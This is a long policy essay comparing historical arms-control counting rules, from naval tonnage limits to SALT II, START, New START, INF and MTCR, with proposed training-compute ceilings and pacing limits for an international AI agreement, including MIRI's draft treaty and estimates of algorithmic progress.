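A new warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. The five powers abandoned their existing battleship programmes and scrapped many older ships, so the treaty achieved its main purpose for over a decade.

The limits in the last row of the table caused the trouble. Most cruisers at the time were much smaller than 10,000 tons and had 6-inch guns. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which historians call treaty cruisers. A smaller ship would probably lose to one built to the limit, so no navy wanted to build below it. Italy and Japan also built some cruisers well over 10,000 tons while declaring that they complied.

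Navies also designed ships to fit the definitions. A ship counted as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to displace less and not count toward its carrier quota. In 1930 the five powers met again, this time in London, and removed this exemption. Article 4 of the resulting *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* forbids small carriers to have guns above 6.1 inches. The treaty also limited the United States, Britain and Japan to 18, 15 and 12 cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan responded with the *Mogami* class, large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. After leaving the treaty system, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

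The second London agreement, the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, was drafted more carefully than earlier agreements. It defines a "minor war vessel" by several features at once: a displacement between 100 and 2,000 tons, no gun above 6.1 inches, no torpedoes and a design speed of no more than 20 knots. A navy that wanted to make such a ship dangerous would have had to change at least one feature that others could check.

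Tonnage was still a reasonable guide to strength, since no 10,000-ton cruiser could fight a battleship on equal terms. The treaty's weakness was that it shifted the competition to cruisers, the largest type of ship whose numbers it did not limit.

### Counting missiles by their tests

A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't see how many warheads are in the missile. This mattered a great deal from the 1970s, when both superpowers deployed missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target. These warheads are called MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. Neither government at the time would let the other's inspectors look under a nose cone, but each could follow the other's test flights by radar and count the reentry vehicles that came down.

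The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, based its count of multiple-warhead missiles on tests. If a missile type had flown even once with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with one. Every launcher of a type that had held or fired such a missile counted too, apart from those used for tests and training. A government therefore couldn't exempt some of its launchers by claiming that they held a single-warhead version.

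The counting rule was deliberately too broad. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like the silos for MIRVed ones. After a long argument, the parties agreed to count every launcher at both fields as MIRVed. The Soviet Union accepted a higher count than the one it claimed because outsiders couldn't tell its silos apart.

Counting the warheads released in tests can also give too low a number. In American data from 1979, the Trident C-4 missile was listed with seven warheads, the most it had released in a flight, although the navy planned to deploy it with eight. For later tests, the two governments counted each time a missile performed the maneuver for releasing a warhead, whether or not it released one. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut the superpowers' strategic arsenals, kept that rule and added a minimum for most new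 missiles, based on how many of the lightest warheads tested on the missile could be carried with 40% of its lift. If a new missile could lift 1,050 kg and its lightest tested warhead weighed 100 kg, 40% of the lift would be enough for 4.2 warheads, and the missile would count as having at least four.

SALT II also had to distinguish bombers from similar aircraft with other jobs. An aircraft was exempt from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 Myasishchev refuelling tankers to meet this standard. For existing bombers with cruise missiles, any visible difference was enough. The US Air Force added curved fairings to the wing roots of its B-52s that carried cruise missiles so that satellites could identify them, but this did not prevent other B-52s from carrying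 the same weapons.

SALT II never entered into force, although both governments said they would respect it. President Reagan abandoned it in 1986, partly because the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-25, a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Moscow described the SS-25 as an improved version of an older missile, which the treaty permitted if its size, weight and lifting capacity had changed by no more than 5%. The two sides disagreed about the measurements.

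### Twenty weapons, ten or one

Arms control treaties have openly undercounted the weapons that bombers can carry. A B-52H can carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, 12 under its wings and eight in its bomb bay. START I, reproduced in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, lets the United States equip a bomber for up to 20 of these missiles but counts each bomber as only ten warheads. New START, signed in 2010 as the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on further reductions, counts each bomber as one warhead.

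| Bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | Most missiles START I allowed it | Warheads START I counted | Warheads New START counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Soviet, later Russian | 16 | 8 | 1 |

START I applied the discount to the first 150 American bombers of this kind and the first 180 Soviet ones. Beyond that, each bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. At the maximum loads, the discounts were worth almost the same to both sides:

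150 × 20 = 3,000 weapons, counted as 1,500

180 × 16 = 2,880 weapons, counted as 1,440

A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. Each side could therefore have had about 1,500 weapons on top of the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads.

The Americans had pushed for this discount. Pifer (2010) explains in *New START* that they considered bombers less dangerous to stability than missiles, because bombers are slow, can turn back and have to get past air defences, which no treaty limited. Bomber weapons were poorly suited to a surprise attack, so it made sense to count them as less than missile weapons. The discount understated the number of weapons but better reflected what worried the negotiators.

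New START counted each bomber as one warhead for a more practical reason. Neither the United States nor Russia keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so a count of the weapons on board would usually have been zero. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), American officials said that they had wanted to count the actual weapons but that Russia refused because it did not want the inspections. Pifer calls the compromise "somewhat arbitrary", but it made the inspectors' job easy because they only had to count aircraft.

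Counting actual weapons also had problems. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted weapons on bombers or in storage at bomber bases. The Federation of American Scientists reported that it then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles to central storage away from those bases. This lowered the count without destroying any weapons. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so a base with 22 B-52s counted as 22 warheads wherever the weapons were, although the aircraft could have carried 440.

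START I came to overcount missile warheads because it assigned each missile type a fixed number, and by 2009 many American missiles carried fewer. Pifer reports that in July 2009 the treaty's rules credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads when it had deployed about 2,200. Russia's figure was almost 3,900, while most analysts put its real total at 2,600 to 2,700. New START instead counted the actual number of warheads on each missile. It was the first treaty that let inspectors count warheads on missiles directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

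Both governments could accept inaccurate counts because each could work out the other's real capacity from the number and type of its aircraft, and the error favored neither side by much. A more accurate count would have required each to open its weapons stores to the other.

Critics thought the counting rules conceded too much. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* argued that Russia could exploit the bomber rule and other gaps until there was "no actual limit" on its strategic warheads. That is nearly true on paper. The treaty allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers and counted each bomber as one warhead, so a state that chose only bombers could have had room for 14,000 cruise missiles, at 20 per aircraft, that counted as 700 warheads. But building that many bombers would have taken many years, satellites would have seen it, and neither side tried it in the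 15 years the treaty was in force. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this left no treaty limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. A week later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the limits on certain conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*.

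### A missile with a disputed range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. The upper limit came from SALT II, in which the two governments had defined intercontinental missiles as those with ranges above the shortest distance between the continental United States and the Soviet Union, about 5,500 km. The INF ban covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles, so nobody had to check the warhead, but it left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. The parties destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

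The INF Treaty listed missiles by name as well as setting a range limit. One was the Soviet Oka, known in the West as the SS-23. Its declared maximum range was only 400 km, below the banned range, though upgrades could have increased it, according to *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024). Naming the Oka avoided an argument about its actual range.

For types that were not on the list, the treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, and its range was the longest distance it had flown in a test. A cruise missile flies more like an aircraft, and its range was the distance it could cover before running out of fuel. Outsiders can see how far a missile flies in a test, but they have to estimate how far it could have gone. Many missiles can also be launched from both land and sea, so the treaty allowed ship- or air-launched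 cruise missiles to be tested at any range from a fixed launcher on land.

According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia tested its 9M729 cruise missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each kind of test could look lawful under these rules, but together they allowed Russia to develop a ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this. In January 2019 it showed foreign military officers the missile's launcher and container. The American broadcaster VOA reported that a Russian general said the missile could fly at most 480 km, and that an older, nearly identical missile could reach 490 km. The officers could not check either number by looking at a container.

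The United States left the treaty that year. Evidence against the claimed range of 480 km came six years later, too late to help the treaty. A 9M729 that Russia fired at Ukraine in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 km, according to a military source cited in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended, but the flight makes the 480 km claim very hard to believe.

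As with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, the parties had agreed on the number but not on a way to measure it. The dispute over the 9M729 was worse because Russia controlled what others could see by choosing the launchers for its tests and deciding what to put on display.

### Trading payload for range

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that seven industrial democracies founded in 1987, limits exports rather than possession. Its members agree to refuse nearly all exports of complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and a range of 300 km is enough to reach important targets in a small region.

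A missile has no single range, because the same rocket flies farther with a lighter load. Ignoring air resistance and a few other losses, the range of a single-stage missile is roughly

range ≈ (exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight when the fuel is gone))² ÷ 9.8

with speed in metres per second and range in metres. Suppose that a missile's structure weighs 1,000 kg, its fuel weighs 2,000 kg and its exhaust leaves at 2,300 metres per second. With a payload of 900 kg:

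(2,300 × ln(3,900 ÷ 1,900))² ÷ 9.8 ≈ 280 km

With 500 kg:

(2,300 × ln(3,500 ÷ 1,500))² ÷ 9.8 ≈ 390 km

A seller could truthfully advertise this missile's range as 280 km, even though the buyer could make it exceed both limits by fitting a lighter warhead. Under the regime's rules, exporters should therefore consider every combination of range and payload that a missile could achieve, not just the advertised one.

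Drones caused a different problem because the regime treats them much like cruise missiles but doesn't cover aircraft with a pilot on board. An American MQ-9 Reaper can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 1,000 km, so it falls under the strictest rules. But it flies slowly, returns after a mission and does much the same work as a crewed aircraft. The United States tried and failed to persuade the other members to loosen the rules, then announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as part of the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

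There is a good case for treating a Reaper as an aircraft, but the United States reinterpreted a shared rule on its own to do so, and other exporters can now do the same for their own products. The payload limit also misses newer weapons that do a great deal of damage. Russia has fired thousands of Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine. They fly much farther than 300 km and destroy themselves on impact like a missile, but the basic model carries only about 50 kg of explosive, a tenth of the regime's payload limit, so exports of such drones face only the regime's looser rules.

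Article V of New START let either party raise a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission. The commission did not have to reach a decision, so Russia could keep saying that the treaty did not cover its nuclear-powered torpedo and nuclear-powered cruise missile.

### Which AI features could support a counting rule

A counting rule can work despite a large error if the error stays constant. A B-52 had as many places for cruise missiles in 2010 as in 1991, so both governments always knew how far the official number was from the real one. The rules failed when the relation between the visible feature and the capability the other side feared changed, or when only the owner could observe that relation. An AI agreement would need a visible feature with a stable link to what a model can do, or at least to how much training a state can carry out.

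A chip's top speed limits how much training it can do, just as the number of places for missiles on a bomber limits how many it can carry. A treaty could therefore assign each type of chip a fixed amount of training, as START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. An H100 running at full speed for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the rule could count every H100 as having done that much training each month, whatever it actually did. A data centre with 1,000 H100s would then be counted as using 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month, more than twice the ceiling in MIRI's draft, even if it only answered customers' questions. That would be far too strict for ordinary business, but negotiators could discount chips as they discounted bombers, for instance by counting a tenth of the full amount where inspectors can confirm that the chips mostly serve customers. The count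 would still be inaccurate, but both sides would know roughly by how much.

Companies would design chips to fit the rule, as navies did with cruisers and as NVIDIA has already done with American export controls. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, because large training runs need both. NVIDIA soon offered Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and Washington had to rewrite the rule a year later. By then Chinese firms had bought many H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, and its engineers worked around the slower connections. In SALT II's terms, the slower connections were a functional difference, but they did not prevent the chip from being used for large training runs.

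The SALT II rule on tests might also work for AI capabilities. Only a passed test settles whether a model has an ability, so a treaty could count every model derived from the same weights as having a forbidden ability once any version has shown it. Owners could no longer defend a model by pointing to its safeguards or to a version that had failed the test. Inspectors would still have to trace which models came from which weights, and they can't do that with satellite images.

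Most AI proposals rely on the amount of computation used in training, but its link to ability is much weaker than the link between chips and computation, because algorithms and data keep improving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that a cap on training computation would therefore not pause AI development, even one set below what developers commonly use. Warships also improved within their tonnage limits, but a navy needed years to design and build a better cruiser, whereas an AI developer can use a better algorithm in its next training run.

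## Setting a ceiling on training compute

A training-compute ceiling, which forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP, is the most developed proposal for what an AI agreement would prohibit. Drafters most often propose banning runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is as clear as 150 kilotons or 10,000 tons, but it would become less strict every year.

### Why count operations

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run from the developer's plan, before any chip starts work. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

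6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who had seen the plan could have calculated beforehand that the run would exceed 10^24 FLOP. Under a limit on capability, a developer might exceed the limit by accident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives this as one reason for counting FLOP. It adds that inspectors can check the total by monitoring chips, and that the total roughly tracks both a model's abilities and its cost. It estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000, which many university departments could afford.

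Other measures are harder to use. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that the quality of training data has no standard measure and that a model's design is hard to express as a number. The number of weights is easy to state, but it tends to rise and fall with training compute, which is easier to monitor.

The link between training compute and ability is the weakest part of the case for a compute threshold, so many supporters treat the threshold only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. MIRI's draft relies on the threshold much more heavily, because it forbids training runs above it outright.

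### How MIRI arrived at 10^24 and 10^22

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants the highest ceiling that would not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, but it says "nobody knows" how high is too high. Nor does anyone know how much training would produce a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself.

MIRI therefore started from existing models. A ceiling of 10^24 is slightly below the computation used for DeepSeek-V3 and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). MIRI considered neither model dangerous in the relevant sense. It thought the leading models of 2025 might be close to some dangerous abilities, since companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. It also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, during which algorithms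 would improve. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

This is a good argument for a low number, but not for 10^24 in particular. A ceiling of 3 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24 would fit the same reasoning, and the institute says it isn't tied to its figures. It calls the choice a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods available when the agreement begins.

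The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, was chosen for more practical reasons. Hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and Scher and colleagues consider models of that size innocuous so far. By inspecting runs between the two thresholds, the treaty's technical body could also learn whether algorithms were still improving despite the agreement. But setting the threshold there is a second gamble, because secret research might make 10^22 FLOP enough for a superintelligence.

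A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI considered this but gave it little weight.

### Other ceilings, and laws that do not ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the figure of 10^24 before MIRI's draft did. It called this the "Moratorium Threshold" and also set a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21, above which developers would need safeguards such as outside audits. A companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), described 10^24 as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti's treaty would forbid states to develop, possess or use models above the ceiling. If governments adopted it today, they would have to switch off the leading commercial models and try to recall others that anyone can download. MIRI's draft avoids this by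 letting people keep using existing models.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a far higher limit of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation that goes into an AI's output. No company had trained a model that large when the essay appeared, so nobody would have had to give up an existing model. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report totals of 10^25 FLOP or more. For systems below the limits, Aguirre would rely on liability and licensing.

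Between these positions, Scholefield and colleagues found proposals at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. One draft, by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 and would bar everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that leaves the choice of threshold to government AI safety institutes, which would audit the models above it and have development paused if they found an unacceptable risk. Such a treaty would be easy to adapt, but a state would sign it without knowing how much it had agreed to put under supervision.

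Existing laws use compute thresholds to impose duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, applies above 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. Neither law forbids training larger models. A ban set too low would deprive the public of useful models, while a threshold set too low in laws like these gives a few companies unnecessary paperwork. Most of the proposed bans still start below the legal thresholds. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would use five times the compute MIRI's ceiling allows without reaching either law's threshold.

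Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates this year's largest at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That estimate compares with the thresholds as follows.

| Threshold in FLOP | Where it comes from | What happens above it | Largest 2026 runs as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti | Developers need safeguards | 300,000 |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Runs need approval and monitoring | 30,000 |
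| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, Miotti | Ban | 300 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Safety duties | 30 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Disclosure duties | 3 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban | 0.3 |

Only Aguirre's cap of 10^27 is still above the computation used for the largest models, and developers may soon reach it. That computation has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and at that pace it would reach the cap in about nine months. MIRI's ceiling would require the leading companies to cut their largest new training runs by a factor of 300.

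### How fast a ceiling decays

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year, the time it takes to fall from one level to another is

years = ln(compute needed now ÷ compute needed later) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from models released between 2012 and 2023, that the yearly factor was about three. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take 10^22 after

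ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

By then, a developer could produce the same model in a training run too small to require reporting under MIRI's draft.

Newer measurements suggest that this happens much sooner. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability on a common index, it measured how quickly the lowest amount of training compute used to reach that level fell. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

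The estimates differ enough to matter a great deal for a treaty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50. The most recent estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower. It combines four measurements into a rate of about 2.5-fold, but mainly reflects the computation needed to run a model, not to train one.

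| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years for an ability to go from 10^24 to 10^22 | Years until a run of 10^24 matches the largest of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The last column assumes the largest runs of 2026 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at the slowest rate, a lawful run would match them in a little over six years.

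None of these rates is well established. Epoch AI found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found rates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, by a method that it calls "quite unreliable". The highest figures are probably too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them. Recent models also spend more computation on reasoning when they run, so some of the apparent saving in training has only moved to a later stage. The ceiling would still fail, though, if a small training run followed by long reasoning gave a state the ability that others fear. Threefold now looks too slow for planning, and tenfold seems a more prudent assumption.

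A low ceiling might slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on scale, so part of the measured progress might stop if large runs did. Ho and colleagues put the total gain over a decade at a factor of 22,000, but for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP it might be as little as a factor of 20, or about 1.35-fold a year. Most of the gain at large scale came from replacing older networks called LSTMs with the transformer, which nearly all leading language models now use. But 10^16 FLOP is a million times smaller than the threshold at which MIRI's monitoring begins. According to Epoch AI, the 2025 paper's experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP and left out improvements in data.

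Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An annual review of the ceiling might come too late to respond to such a discovery. Progress could speed up, too, as AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli modelled whether such systems could keep accelerating AI progress with no additional chips or human researchers, and found that they did in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. But MIRI's draft would leave today's models running, so the people setting the ceiling could not assume that only humans were looking for better algorithms.

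### What the count leaves out

A FLOP count doesn't reflect the quality of the training data, which is perhaps its largest omission. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores substantially higher than GPT-3 did in 2020 on a broad multiple-choice exam, although the two took about the same amount of compute to train. Epoch AI thinks that cleaner, more carefully chosen and artificially generated text may explain more of such gains than new algorithms do.

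Reinforcement learning poses a different problem. MIRI's draft counts the operations used in this training, but nobody outside the companies has enough data to say how much each additional FLOP improves a model's abilities. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. The drafters therefore could not tell whether a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would be strict or generous.

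A ceiling on training also doesn't cover the computation a developer uses to run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods that improve a finished model's results by giving it more computation for each problem. The UK institute saw the same effect in its simulated network attacks. Of these ceilings, only Aguirre's speed limit addresses this directly, but 100,000 H100s is a very generous allowance for one system. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a million copies of a model working on related tasks counted as one system or a million. Scher and colleagues concede that their approach may depend too much on training needing large amounts of computation, and that there are early signs of this changing.

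Even the counting is less exact than it looks. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, so a literal reader could argue that most of a modern run does not count at all. MIRI's draft closes that gap with its rule on precision, but leaves another. Suppose a developer uses an existing model with 100 billion weights to write a trillion tokens of training text. At about two operations per weight for each token, this takes

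2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a fifth of MIRI's ceiling. The EU's rule includes such work in the total, but the draft would leave it out because it counts only computation that adjusts weights. Negotiators could fix both problems with a few careful sentences. Data and longer reasoning are much harder to deal with, because they change what a given number of FLOP can achieve.

### Lowering the ceiling or freezing the methods

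The simplest response to algorithmic progress is to lower the ceiling as fast as algorithms improve. Miotti's treaty provides for a review at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that governments revisit such thresholds every couple of months. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, a ceiling that began at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two. By then it would forbid runs that cost $10,000 at 2025 prices and that sixteen H100s could finish in under three weeks. The ban would reach ordinary university research, and inspectors would have to search for clusters that are very hard to find.

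The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is instead meant to limit how quickly better algorithms weaken the ceiling. Under Article IV, any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, which the treaty's technical body maintains. Inspectors compare the training code with the list before they approve a run. MIRI expects the list to allow algorithms that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. If the list worked, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years after signature would produce a model not much better than one trained with the same compute on the first day. An unlisted algorithm in the code would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

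This is a sensible addition, because inspectors can compare code with a list more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is. It would work less well for data. The list could specify approved ways of filtering or generating text, but a company could spend years using them to build a better dataset. The list also doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, where developers need no approval. If progress continued there, small unreported runs would eventually become dangerous, so the draft also restricts research.

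### Whether research limits bring the vagueness back

Article VIII covers research that "would materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes training methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop it. It also covers training spread across many sites, better ways to make AI chips and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. States could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

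A number was supposed to replace words like "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically". Applying them also requires predicting what a discovery will lead to. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a specific application. An official applying Article VIII that year would probably have let the work proceed, and it turned out to be the most important AI advance of the decade. Negotiators of both the NPT and the nuclear test ban faced a similar problem with "preparation" and left the word out.

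The parties could try to replace these words with a measurement, but the evidence on scale suggests that a small test would miss the methods that matter most. They might train a small reference model with and without a new method, and restrict any method that saved more than a fifth of the computation. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, however, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A method that saved too little to be restricted in a small test could therefore save much more in a large run, and testing at full size would mean carrying out the research that the treaty is meant to prevent.

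Scher and colleagues rely instead on an institution, a division that would answer researchers' questions about where the boundary lies and adjust it over time. They compare it to the American officials who decide which nuclear information is secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. Such rulings can make a vague rule more precise case by case. But in 1946 most people with the relevant knowledge had worked on one government project, whereas AI researchers are spread across private companies and universities and have published much of what they know. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the restricted research. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers, records of where these people work and auditors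 placed inside some organisations. These measures would put researchers under a great deal of surveillance to enforce a rule whose limits they could not always know.

The ceiling itself would be clear despite the vagueness of the research clause. Washington and Beijing could disagree about whether a paper on training methods was lawful and still agree that a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP was not. But the research clause would matter more each year. If it failed and training efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP two years after signature would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^26 FLOP would have at signature, without anyone exceeding the limit.

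## Choosing between a fixed limit, a limit relative to the frontier and a limit on speed

A ceiling in FLOP stays fixed while the technology advances. Drafters can instead set the limit some distance behind the best existing models, so that it moves with them, or let every state advance but restrict how fast.

### Wordings so far

The best-known relative definition comes from the UK government, which defined frontier AI for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit's declaration used the same phrase, and the United States and China both endorsed it. But "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the threshold is roughly GPT-4's level, and many models now meet it, including some that anyone can download. If it means the day someone reads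 the text, only a handful of models qualify at any time, and each drops out as better ones appear. The ambiguity did no harm in the declaration, which prohibited nothing, but under a treaty, which models were legal would depend on how "today's" was read.

The EU AI Act combines a relative definition with a fixed number. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", then presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. This year's largest training runs used about 30 times that much, so the Act now presumes that some models match the most advanced ones when they are well behind. California's SB 53 avoids this mismatch by defining a frontier model only by its training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

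OpenAI has suggested a different reference point. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems harsh, since human ability is at least a roughly stable reference point. But models already outperform people at many tasks, so the principle means little until someone specifies how far ahead they may get.

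Proposals to limit speed are newer and even less precise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AIs above a chosen level of ability. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. No government has adopted such a limit. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

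### What a state gives up under each

Suppose that the largest run today uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that developers outside the agreement keep increasing the size of their largest runs fivefold a year, the growth rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A state inside the agreement could then train models up to these sizes, in FLOP:

| Years after signature | Largest run outside the agreement | Limit fixed at today's largest run | Limit at a tenth of the largest run | Limit that doubles every year |
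|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 7.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.8 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^27 |

Under the fixed limit, the state starts level with everyone else. After one year it may train with 20% of what outsiders use, and after three years with less than 1%. How far it falls behind therefore depends on who stays out, and if every capable state joins, nobody falls behind.

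Under the limit of one tenth, the state gives up its rank but not its progress. It reaches today's largest run after

ln(10) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months

If today's largest models are dangerous, this limit only postpones the danger by 17 months.

The delay in ability would be shorter still, because algorithms also improve. If they become ten times more efficient each year and the state can use the same methods as the leader, effective compute (computation multiplied by efficiency) grows 50-fold a year. A tenfold gap then amounts to ln(10) ÷ ln(50) ≈ 0.59 years, or about seven months. Finke estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by the same amount, so on these assumptions a limit of one tenth would keep China about as far behind as it is now. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently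 in second place.

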